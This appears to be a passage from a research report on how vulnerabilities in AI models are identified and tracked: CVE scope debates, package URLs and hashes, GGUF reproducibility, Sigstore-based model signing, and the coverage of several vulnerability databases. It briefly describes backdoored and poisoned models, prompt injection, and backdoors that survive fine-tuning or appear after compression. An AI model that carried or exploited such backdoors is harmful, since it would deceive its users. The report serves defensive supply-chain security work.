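1. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and assigns the responsibility for each kind of attack as follows:

| Attack | Where NVIDIA puts the fault |
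|---|---|
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | The service, for allowing unlimited queries or giving too much detail in its answers |
| Recovering private training data | The surrounding system, which needs privacy protection or monitoring |
| Inputs that cause wrong or forbidden answers | The application, for not detecting or limiting them |
| Code that runs during loading | The loader or the file format |
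| A backdoor from deliberately poisoned data | Possibly the model itself |

NVIDIA makes an exception for the backdoor because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track. Even then, it thinks checks on where data and models came from will often work better than a CVE.

A good test for assigning a CVE identifier is whether the problem is specific to one model. By this test, a backdoor in one company's weights is a better candidate than a jailbreak that works on most language models. The test also keeps the list from filling with entries nobody can use. Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models by April 2025. Giving each a CVE identifier would create 40% as many records as Maugeri studied, and many would concern files that are merely in a risky format.

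The other argument, that the model is "working as designed", is weaker. It could be used to excuse almost anything, since a backdoored model also does exactly what its weights make it do, and a program with a bug does exactly what its code makes it do. Whether a behaviour is a flaw depends on what the developer intended, which is hard to establish for a general-purpose model. NVIDIA's account of the CVE definition also mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and omits the part about behaviours that break a security policy.

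The argument works best for models behind an online service, where the operator can limit and monitor queries. If a downloaded model's weights reveal someone's medical records, an attacker can query a private copy as often as they like, and no operator or application can stop them. Such a leak is specific to one model and users could act on a warning, so it seems to pass NVIDIA's better test.

The comparison with SQL injection is also limited. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database query, but Cisco, which sells AI security products, points out that AI systems generally don't separate the two. An application's developer can reduce the damage from prompt injection but can't reliably filter it out.

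NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes its own models. But it accepts what its argument implies for its software. When HiddenLayer found that a malicious model could write files onto a user's machine through NVIDIA's NeMo framework, the identifier, CVE-2024-0129, was assigned to NeMo.

### What happens to flaws without a number

Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, argues that defenders lose track of flaws that have no shared identifier. Researchers describe the same flaw under different names on blogs and in separate advisories. Security teams then can't easily remove duplicates, compare severity or set deadlines for repairs, and scanners lack a defined target. A similar situation led MITRE to start the CVE list in 1999.

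Even ordinary software flaws can be listed without a CVE identifier. At least nine advisories on HiddenLayer's page carry only the company's own number. One concerns TensorFlow Probability, which, like Keras, could run an attacker's code while loading a model. A tool that searches only for CVE identifiers would find the Keras flaw but miss the one in TensorFlow Probability.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) proposes bringing harmful components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, into the CVE programme or something closely connected to it. The company argues that defenders already use this infrastructure, so extending it would be the fastest way to get a new standard adopted. It sells security products and owns Protect AI, so it would probably benefit from the change.

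Rule 4.1.8 already lets a CNA accept backdoored models, so Palo Alto Networks overstates the problem when it describes them as outside the CVE programme's scope. But acceptance is optional, so whether a model is listed depends on which CNA received the report, and developers can't rely on the list. The January 2026 proposal doesn't explain how a record would identify a model's exact version or its renamed copies, and without that a CVE identifier wouldn't reach many users.

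The CWE catalogue offers some support for giving models CVE identifiers. Cisco reports that the catalogue's July 2024 release added CWE-1426, for failing to check an AI system's output, and updated CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly. CVE defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product. An image classifier that can be fooled by changing a few pixels seems to be an instance of CWE-1039, although a CNA would still have to decide whether the mistake affects security.

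Many companies also give researchers no clear place to report such problems, and a CVE identifier can't help with a flaw that is never reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies that provide models were the most likely to mention them.

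### The working group and its playbook

The CVE programme has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its board discussed a temporary AI working group in June that year (CVE Program, 2024), and Keller dates the group's formation to August. By 21 August, the group was collecting real cases to help define what was in scope. The programme's CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers, kept getting the same kinds of question (CVE Program, 2024).

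Progress was slow. According to January 2025 minutes (CVE Program, 2025), a survey on how to assign numbers had produced "surprisingly mixed results", and the group was still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architectures and parameters. By the end of April, it had a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records (CVE Program, 2025).

The board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe it as a guide for organisations that release products containing AI, focused on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group had concluded that most issues arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members hadn't decided whether to publish the guide as a white paper or a blog post, but supported adding worked examples to the CVE website.

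The programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook since. The August 2026 rules mention AI only as an example of a technology that CNAs must not treat differently, and their list of changes doesn't mention it. A more urgent problem for the programme is the flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, according to the CVE Program (2026). The programme has also proposed a pilot in which leading AI companies would become CNAs for the flaws their models find. Neither the forum nor the pilot addresses whether a model can itself be the affected product.

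This delay makes it harder for CNAs to apply the rule that favours assigning a number in doubtful cases, because the rule works only if they can recognise a doubtful case. A few published examples would help them more than another definition. The group has been collecting such examples since its first month.

### Laws, other countries and separate lists

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, an American bill from 2024, would have required NIST and CISA to bring AI flaws into the NVD and the CVE programme. Another bill from that year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to update the NVD. Congress passed neither before its term ended in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends sharing known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels and creating a new centre for exchanging information about threats to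 AI. Palo Alto Networks cites both recommendations in support of its proposal.

European databases cover the same software flaws under their own numbers. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-2651* shows that the MLflow flaw that let users overwrite each other's models is also EUVD-2026-31642 in the European Union's database. GCVE is a European numbering scheme that doesn't depend on a central authority. Its AI extension, described in GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), marks records that AI helped to write, not flaws in models. It is unclear whether China's national databases have a category for harmful models.

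In *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, a talk at the VulnCon security conference, Kian and Ferguson (2025) asked whether existing systems can adapt to AI or whether the field needs new ones. Both work at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that doesn't sell security products. According to an AI-written review, the talk compared CVE, CWE and CVSS with two newer disclosure frameworks and presented no new data.

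At least one separate list already exists. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* presents CVE-AI, which collects reports from people who attack models to find their weaknesses. It is meant to help users anticipate problems with a particular model and help researchers learn which attacks work. A list like this can record a jailbreak or a biased answer without debate over whether it fits the CVE definition. But a security team would have to know the list exists and connect it to their tools, which already include the CVE list.

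## Matching a database record to the model in use

A database record can warn people about a model only if their tools can detect that they are using the model. For ordinary packages, Dependabot does this by comparing names and version numbers. Models don't have ordered version numbers, so tools need another way to identify them.

### Taking a package URL apart

The AI Risk Database let users look up a model by its package URL, or purl. Robust Intelligence gave this example at the launch:

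```
pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english@da4550f926c3cc88b2a4617ce78db8145801a8f5
```

It identifies one version of a small model that labels English sentences as positive or negative. A purl can have seven parts, and this one uses four:

| Part | In this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `pkg` | The string is a package URL |
| Type | `huggingface` | The naming rules to apply, and the default hub |
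| Namespace | None | The account that owns the repository |
| Name | `distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english` | The repository |
| Version | `da4550f9…` | The commit |
| Qualifiers | None | Extra details, such as the address of a different hub |
| Subpath | None | A location inside the package |

Ecma International's *ECMA-427* (2025) made the format a formal standard. Each separator has a fixed meaning (the @ sign, for example, comes before the version), so any program can split the string the same way.

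Package URL's *PURL TYPES* sets the rules for each type of purl. The version is optional, and a purl without one refers to the repository in general. A GitHub purl can use either a commit or a tag as its version, but a Hugging Face purl can use only a commit. The Hugging Face rule is safer because a commit always refers to the same files, whereas an owner can move a tag to different ones.

A purl is less precise about files. Many repositories hold the same weights in several formats, and the purl rules for Hugging Face have no field for the format. If a scanner flags the pickle file in a repository that also has a Safetensors file, a tool that compares only purls would warn all of the repository's users, including those who load only the Safetensors file.

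The Hugging Face type is for models, and there is no separate rule for datasets. The list has a type for MLflow but none for Ollama or ModelScope. A record about a file on either hub could use the "generic" type, which can include a download address and a checksum.

### File hashes and product names

A tool can also compare a file's SHA-256 hash with the hashes of known bad files. This works whatever the file is called and whichever hub hosts it, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so an altered copy won't match.

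Purls and hashes therefore fail in different situations. The table assumes that a record lists both the commit and the hash of the weights file, and that one of these changes then happens:

| Change | Does the full purl still match? | Does the weights file's hash still match? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner edits the model card | No | Yes |
| The owner adds Python code | No | Yes |
| Somebody copies the files to another account | No | Yes |
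| Somebody fine-tunes the model | No | No |
| Somebody compresses the model | No | No |

A match can also be wrong. If the problem was a malicious Python file and the record lists only the hash of the weights file, it would also match copies of the model that lack the malicious file. The record has to give the hash of the file that causes the harm.

The NVD uses a third method, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which identifies a product mainly by its vendor, name and version. People have to choose these identifiers, and they have chosen different ones for React. A model would be harder to identify this way. If a hobbyist compresses a company's model and uploads it to Hugging Face, the vendor could be the hobbyist, the company or the hub.

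Security teams already struggle to match vulnerability records to ordinary software. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers made it hard to connect flaws to affected products. Olandt recommended including package URLs (purls) in the list of a product's components and searching for them directly.

### When the repository changes after the download

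Most code that loads a model gives only its name. The second line below also fixes the commit:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained("account/model")
AutoModel.from_pretrained("account/model", revision="<full commit hash>")
```

With the first line, a tool that reads the code can't tell which version of the model the program uses. The computer may still hold a copy from last year or may have downloaded a new one this morning.

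If an attacker controls a popular account for two hours and uploads a malicious commit to a model's repository, a record that lists only the repository's name would alert everyone who has ever used the model. Listing the commit would make the record much more useful, but only to people who know which commit they have.

Listing too few commits is also dangerous. A record that listed only the commits with Mir2k's altered templates would miss people who had downloaded the hidden program earlier.

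Hugging Face recommends pinning the commit, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but its libraries don't require it. Pinning protects developers from later malicious updates, but it also stops them from receiving fixes automatically.

### When somebody fine-tunes the model

A fine-tuned model has a new name and different weights, so neither the purl nor the hash identifies its parent. On Hugging Face, the main link to the parent is the optional `base_model` tag. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,765 (22.2%) had a named parent, and it is unknown how many of the others had a parent that was not named.

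Even with a complete record of model lineage, a database shouldn't copy every warning from a model to those derived from it. Four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the flagged sentiment classifier had moved to Safetensors, so a warning about pickle would be wrong for their weights files. A backdoor, however, can survive both fine-tuning and a change of format. Each database record therefore needs to specify whether the problem is in the weights or in the file that holds them.

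### When somebody compresses it and posts it elsewhere

KIberblick could trace timdedid's model to Ollama's hub because the file there was identical. Compressing a model normally prevents this kind of match. Two people who compress the same model with the same program can get files with different hashes, even if neither tampers with it.

The difference comes from rounding. A common GGUF quantization method divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a low-precision code, along with a scale for each block that converts the codes back into approximate weights. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some processors and compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny change in rounding can affect which scale the program chooses, and therefore which bytes it stores.

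Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weights file. For 148 of the other 198, an outsider could get the source weights and any calibration data used in compression. But none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release used. The GGUF format has no field for this information, so the result reflects the format as well as the publishers' habits.

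Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the model cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After they worked out the missing rounding setting and, for some models, how strongly the publisher had compressed each tensor, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

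One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse. It isn't the default in llama.cpp, but making it the default would be worthwhile because Hugging Face could then rebuild a compressed file from the stated original and check whether the hashes match. If they did, records about the original's weights could apply to the copy too.

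The alternative is to accept small differences and look for suspicious ones, but this can miss tampering, so security requires the files to match exactly. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding differences, and that their test did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

### The OSV advisory format

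Many scanners read advisories in the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format. Google (2021) introduced it because each programming community kept its own vulnerability database. A shared format lets a tool read all of these databases without a separate converter for each.

An OSV advisory names a package and the ecosystem it comes from, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *OSV Schema*, a page from OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that maintains the format, lists the ecosystems the databases cover, and none is a model hub. The format therefore works for a flaw in transformers or Diffusers, which developers install from PyPI, but has no standard way to identify a malicious model on Hugging Face.

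Adding Hugging Face to OSV's list of ecosystems would be a reasonable start. OSV can describe a range of Git commits in source code, and Hugging Face repositories also use Git, so an advisory for a model could identify the commit that introduced a problem and the one that removed it. But duplicated repositories lose that history, so the advisory wouldn't match most copies.

### Bills of materials for AI

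A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When a new vulnerability record appears, a company can search its lists instead of asking every team what it uses. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally covered ordinary software. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added separate AI and dataset profiles in 2024.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
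|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, purl, hashes | Name, version, purl, hashes |
| About a model | Task, design, inputs and outputs, test results, limitations | Type, training details, test results, limitations, safety risk |
| About a dataset | Contents, sensitive data, who is responsible for it | Size, how people collected it, known biases, personal data |
| Links between components | Ancestors and variants of a component | Relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on" |

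Links to parent models and training datasets could help with derived models. If a company's bill of materials lists a fine-tuned model and names its parent, a search for the parent's purl will find the product. If the bill of materials names the training dataset, a warning about poisoned data can reach a company that has never seen the dataset.

Most of the AI fields are optional, though, and the information is often missing at the source. Few models on Hugging Face list a training dataset, so a tool that builds a bill of materials from the hub's data would usually leave that field blank. Stalnaker (2025), whose *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* covers 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, also notes that little is known about the relationships that produce these models. Nguyen and colleagues say the use of AI bills of materials to record security and origins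 is still at an early stage.

A company knows which models its developers chose for its own product, and it can record the exact commits and file hashes when it builds the software. That would be enough to match a database record about those files, even if the company knows nothing about the models and data used to create them.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which they compare to VEX, a format in which a supplier can state whether a known flaw affects its product. If a company used a flagged repository but loaded only the Safetensors file, it could explain that once so that its customers wouldn't each have to investigate the same alert.

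### How model signing works

A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who published them. A digital signature connects the hash to a person or an organisation. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to models. Their method works like this:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms their identity.
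2. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The program hashes the model's files and signs the result with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the signature.
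6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

The publisher no longer needs the private key after signing, so it doesn't have to be stored safely for years, which was one of the main nuisances of older systems. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign commits with long-lived keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found fewer than 2% of models used this feature.

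The OpenSSF Model Signing specification standardises the signature file. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the file lists every item in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. Verification therefore fails if someone swaps a configuration file, even if the signed weights are unchanged. The specification also allows other kinds of key, such as those a company manages itself.

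To check a model, the user runs a command with the model's location, the signature file, and the expected signer's identity. The program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files, and compares the hashes with those in the signed list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends doing this right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model.

Hashing takes up most of the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14 GB model in 1.4 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. Signing the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is 2,276 GB, took about 32 minutes, partly because the model didn't fit in the server's memory. Creating the signature itself added about half a second. Checking a signature adds only a few milliseconds, but the user has to hash the files first, often on a slower computer.

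Signing has started to spread among publishers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue with the OpenSSF format. But users still have to check the signatures by hand to get any protection from them.

### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since someone with a particular identity signed them. Checking it would reveal any change that a hub, or an intruder on the hub, made after the publisher signed the model. Publishers can also search the public log for signatures made in their name. If an attacker takes over an account and signs a malicious model, the signature may pass the check at first, but the real owner can find the unexpected entry and warn people.

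A signature can be valid regardless of how the model behaves. Mir2k could have signed both of its malicious models, and the signatures would have been valid. A company that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data could also sign it. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that signing alone gives no information about what a model does or how it was produced, and CoSAI makes the same point about performance, fairness and robustness.

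The user also has to know which signer's identity to expect. Someone fooled by a repository that imitates OpenAI's may copy the identity from the repository's page, and the check will succeed. The user has to get the identity from somewhere else, such as the company's own website.

CoSAI would let publishers sign further claims, such as how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may still be false. If the publisher lied, the signed claim is evidence against them that a database could record.

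A signature on the original model doesn't cover a compressed copy. The person who compressed it can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't prove they started from the signed original or compressed it honestly. Liu and Tsai recommend that this person also sign a list of everything that went into the compression, so that other people can repeat the process. Repeating it won't expose an attack built into the original weights, including one designed to appear only after compression.

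Matching is harder still for products that combine several parts. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that some systems assemble models, adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and prompt templates while running. Each part can have a valid signature even if nobody has tested the combination.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose a way for developers to prove whether an item was in a model's training data without revealing the rest of the data. The developer first publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the full list of training data, and later proofs are checked against that commitment. After someone finds a poisoned dataset, developers could use such a proof to show whether they had included it. The proof covers only the list the developer committed to, so a dishonest developer could leave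 the dataset off.

### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how flagged models spread. They searched GitHub for the names from Insights DB and used Hugging Face data to find fine-tuned models and Spaces, which are applications hosted on the site.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
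| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, with 22,963 downloads between them |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. One came from Activepieces, an automation tool whose Hugging Face plug-in uses the sentiment classifier. Someone who installs the tool may never see the model's name or the warning on its page.

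Four flagged models are the parents of 206 of the 419 fine-tuned models, and YOLO11, an image-recognition model from Ultralytics, accounts for 100 on its own. The 24 models derived from the sentiment classifier have more than half of the downloads. Scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419, but most of the sentiment classifier's 24 had no scan result, so the low number is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

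#### How the code loads them

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests. They replaced each flagged model's name with the same placeholder and converted the code into graphs that show how data moves through it. A search for frequently repeated pieces of these graphs gave 195 distinct patterns, which they sorted into four groups:

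- The code passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads it.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It loads the model only if some condition holds.

The conditions in the last group only decided things like which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy. They did not include security checks, and none of the patterns checked a hash, a signature or the publisher's identity.

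That finding is weaker than it sounds. The search kept only the 50 most common patterns for each library, so it could miss a check that a few careful projects perform. The researchers also removed most text values, including commit identifiers, from the graphs before searching, so the patterns can't show how many developers specified a fixed commit. A company might also check its models in a separate script or before copying them to its own servers.

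The study can't prove that no projects check signatures, but so few models are signed that it would be surprising if many did.

#### From a reference to a real risk

The study's most important assumption is that the scanners' flags are correct, because Insights DB also flags harmless files. At the rate that the MalHug scanner found malicious models in 2024, the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025 would contain about 180. Even if all 180 were among the 16,977 names, about 99% of the flags would mark something other than a malicious model. MalHug may have missed many malicious models, but that share would be substantially lower only if it had missed most of them.

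Scanners often flag harmless YOLO models. YOLO11's 100 descendants count towards the spread of "vulnerable" models, although nobody has shown that YOLO11 contains anything malicious.

The most-referenced model on the list is a tiny image generator that Hugging Face made for testing software. It has 976 references in 350 repositories, mostly in automated tests. Removing it would still leave at least 4,690 repositories, so it doesn't explain the overall result. The total probably includes other test models too.

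A model's name in public code also doesn't show that anyone loaded the unsafe file. The code may be an abandoned experiment or a list of models for users to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their counts as possible exposure. They couldn't search private code, so the true number of references is probably higher.

They did go further for 289 of the models and checked whether the code loaded them in a way that matched the reported problem. They found 553 such cases:

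| How the code loaded the model | Cases |
|---|---|
| Through a function that the researchers class as having no safeguard against unsafe pickle files | 272 |
| Through a function with a safeguard that the code turned off or didn't mention | 261 |
| Through Keras, without mentioning safe mode | 16 |
| Through TensorFlow, in an unsafe format | 4 |

This is much better evidence than a name in a file, but the second and third rows include code that may be safe. PyTorch's `weights_only` and Keras's safe mode are on by default, so code that doesn't mention them is still protected on an up-to-date system. The transformers library normally chooses a Safetensors file if the repository has one. The study doesn't separate developers who turned a safeguard off from those who relied on the default, and it didn't include running the programs to see which file they loaded.

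A clearer warning sign is that the code turned on `trust_remote_code` in 48 cases, although that doesn't mean the repositories contained anything malicious.

A warning might be relevant in any of the 5,040 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing such warnings in the shared functions that download models, such as Hugging Face's `hf_hub_download`, which several libraries use. These functions receive the model's real name, even if the program assembled it while running, and can look up the exact commit. The warning should also depend on which file the program is about to load. Otherwise, every YOLO user would see it, and most would soon ignore it.

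## Who maintains the databases and what goes unrecorded

Warnings shown during a download depend on vulnerability records. For AI models, volunteers, security companies, university researchers and government agencies write, check and update these records.

### Who runs each database

The government-funded lists for ordinary software are the busiest. The CVE programme had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by 18 September, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). NIST added detail to nearly 42,000 records in 2025 (NIST, 2026). Among the databases for AI models, only those that a scanner fills automatically are close to that size.

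| Database | Started | Who runs it | What one entry covers | Size | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | 1999 | MITRE, under contract to CISA | A flaw in a product | Over 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September | New records every day |
| NVD | 2005 | NIST | A CVE record, sometimes with added detail | Nearly 42,000 records enriched in 2025 | New records every day |
| AVID | 2022 | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | A failure or test result | 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities in March 2026 | 277 reports added in early 2026 |
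| AI Risk Database | 2023 | Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco; MITRE hosts the site | A model | Over 260,000 models in August 2023 | Site online in August 2026 |
| Insights DB | About 2024 | Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks | Scan findings for a model | 51,700 flagged models in April 2025 | In use in January 2026 |
| CVE-AI | Not stated | ModelOriented | A report from someone who attacked a model | Not stated | Not stated |

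A company that wants to copy records into its own scanner also needs permission to reuse them. The AI Risk Database's 2023 terms prohibit commercial use without the operator's agreement. AVID invited development teams to use its data when it announced its 2026 update, but the announcement doesn't specify a licence. CVE-AI's introductory page doesn't specify one either.

AVID relies on volunteers and on findings from other organisations. Majumdar promised a new release every week or two after the 2026 update, which is a demanding schedule for volunteers. Robust Intelligence and Protect AI offered their databases for free while selling related products. Such a database is partly an advertisement, so its owner has less reason to maintain it once it stops attracting customers.

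CVE-AI appears to be a university project, and such projects often stall when a grant ends or a student graduates. Its introductory page has no date, so a visitor can't tell from it whether anyone still reads submissions. ModelOriented limits CVE-AI to deliberate attacks and leaves accidental harm to the incident databases.

Bounties pay for individual findings, and they do bring in reports, as Protect AI's huntr and Mozilla's 0DIN have shown.

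A bug bounty needs a sponsor who wants the flaw found. Meta had good reason to pay for reports of flaws in React, which it created, but hardly anyone has a reason to pay for a report on a model that an anonymous account uploaded last week. Bounties also tend to reward whoever finds a flaw first, not the people who later confirm the report or correct it when it goes out of date.

### How much of Hugging Face the databases cover

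The table compares the most recent figures for each database with the 3.27 million public model repositories that Hugging Face had in November 2026.

| What was counted | Number | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Models with garak results in AVID | 6 | 0.0002% |
| All AVID reports, if each covered a different model | 740 | 0.02% |
| Flagged models in Insights DB | 51,700 | 1.6% |
| Models in the AI Risk Database | 260,000 | 7.9% |
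| Repositories that Protect AI had scanned | 1.41 million | 43% |

The shares are rough, because some of the counts are years older than the total and the AI Risk Database also includes models from PyTorch Hub. They still show that manual review can cover only a small fraction of repositories. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each repository would need about 270 years of full-time work. At the same pace, keeping up with the nearly 2,800 models added each day would take 58 people working eight hours every day.

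Human reviewers probably shouldn't aim for full coverage, because most repositories matter to few people besides their owners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that 687,653 models had at least one like and one download as of 20 January 2025. That is about half the number of repositories Protect AI had scanned by April 2025, so a large part of the hub seems not to have met even this very low threshold.

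Use is probably far more concentrated than that. Suppose downloads follow a pattern common in popularity rankings: the second most popular model gets half as many downloads as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on down the list. With 3.27 million models, the totals would be:

| Models with a good record | Share of the hub | Share of all downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.03% | 48% |
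| Top 10,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| Top 100,000 | 3% | 78% |

The real distribution may be more or less lopsided, but a few thousand careful records on the right models would almost certainly help more people than a million thin ones. The six models in AVID's garak records are at least well known. Most of the models listed on the AI Risk Database's front page look like student coursework.

Reviewers would need to count downloads of a model's copies as well as the original, since a compressed version can have ten times as many. They also couldn't rely on popularity to find malicious models, because attackers can inflate download counts, and Mir2k's account was new when it published its two malicious models. Automatic scanners are better suited to finding them, because they can check every upload with little effort.

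### Problems that developers report elsewhere

Developers often discuss a security problem on the project's page and never report it to a database. Nguyen and colleagues searched discussions around AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub to find out how often this happens.

The researchers started with the 687,653 models and followed links from the model cards, finding 8,972 connections between Hugging Face and GitHub projects. These projects had about 2.2 million discussions, including proposed code changes. Only about 1% contained an obvious security word such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The researchers then labelled several hundred discussions by hand and trained a small language model to recognise other security discussions, which brought the total to 312,868.

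Only 320 of these, or about one in 1,000, were linked to a CVE identifier. The number of discussions was also growing quickly, rising on Hugging Face from 487 in 2022, when the site introduced its discussion feature, to 4,773 in 2024.

The total of 312,868 overstates the number of security flaws. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 13.3% of the discussions weren't about security. They also defined security broadly enough to include accidental loss of availability. Among the 753 discussions that were about security under this definition, the most common problem was incompatibility, such as a program crashing because it couldn't read a file, which most security teams would call an ordinary bug.

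A rough correction is possible:

- 312,868 discussions, less 13.3% false positives, leaves about 271,000;
- 34.5% of the genuine posts in the sample mentioned incompatibility, and removing that share leaves about 178,000;
- 320 out of 178,000 is still only 0.18%.

GitHub supplied 97% of the discussions but only about half of the sample, so the corrected total could be far off. One flaw can also produce dozens of posts, and people may discuss a flaw that has a CVE identifier without mentioning the identifier. The study therefore doesn't show that 178,000 records are missing, but it does show that much of what developers know about problems in AI projects is in discussion threads that vulnerability scanners don't read.

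Some of these threads describe the kinds of problems missing from the databases. One user reported that a downloaded image dataset contained malicious addresses and phishing sites. Another found that a fine-tuned version of Vicuna, a chatbot model, added web links that nobody had asked for. In March 2026, AVID had no reports about a faulty or poisoned dataset.

Threads can also warn people faster than a database can, though only those who read them. When an attacker published versions of the Ultralytics package that installed cryptocurrency miners, users noticed that the package didn't match its source code and reported the mismatch on GitHub. The main thread drew more than 150 interactions, and developers of other affected projects opened their own. Formal disclosure can be slower, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which it took up to 392 days.

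Even a perfect record of these problems would often include no fix. In the sample, problems with models and data made up about 16% of the issues the researchers coded, but fixes for them made up only 6% of the solutions. The researchers found only six solutions for data problems, such as removing names from medical texts before training.

### Why reports don't get written or checked

Long forms discourage people from reporting. The early contributors who disliked AVID's form had decided to fill it in, and nobody knows how many others gave up. The CVE process has a similar problem. According to the CVE Program, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, said at a July 2026 forum on AI-generated reports that the process can burden volunteer maintainers because it suits organisations with their own security teams.

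AVID's tool for drafting reports from a link makes them easier to submit, but it doesn't make them easier to check, and time for checking may already be scarcer than time for submitting. Nguyen and colleagues spent about 304 hours analysing their 753 posts, or 24 minutes each. At that rate, one person working full time would need more than 60 years to analyse all 312,868. Deciding only whether each post describes a real problem would be faster than the researchers' detailed classification, but even at five minutes a post it would take 13 years.

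Some participants in the CVE forum had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more as reports became easier to produce. They described duplicates, false positives and long, polished reports of flaws that didn't exist, some of which referred to files or functions that weren't in the project. Obvious nonsense was becoming rarer, which made the remaining bad reports harder to spot. Participants named triage, deciding which reports are real and urgent, as the main bottleneck.

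AI also saves reviewers some work. Participants used it to draft CVE records, reproduce flaws and compare reports, but most still had a bigger workload. Open-source maintainers in particular saw little reduction in manual effort. These answers came from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial, so it can't show how common each problem is.

Some bad reports are easy to filter out. Ayala's team is building a tool called MINT that checks, before a maintainer reads a report, whether the files it names exist. A model database could also check that the repository, commit and file in a report are real. This would catch invented details but not false claims about how a real model behaves, which somebody would have to test.

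Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data, disputed at the forum that the growing number of records was a crisis. He argued that the CVE list exists to name flaws and that its growth partly reflects better reporting. Only a small share of the flaws need urgent action. His argument is fair for published records, but maintainers still have to read the false reports that never become records.

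Users of the AI Risk Database were supposed to share the work of checking reports by voting on them, but in August 2026 the five reports on MITRE's front page had six upvotes in total. If the page ranks reports by votes, a false report would need only two upvotes to reach second place. Six votes are too few to distinguish good reports from bad ones, and they give contributors little sign that anyone has read their work.

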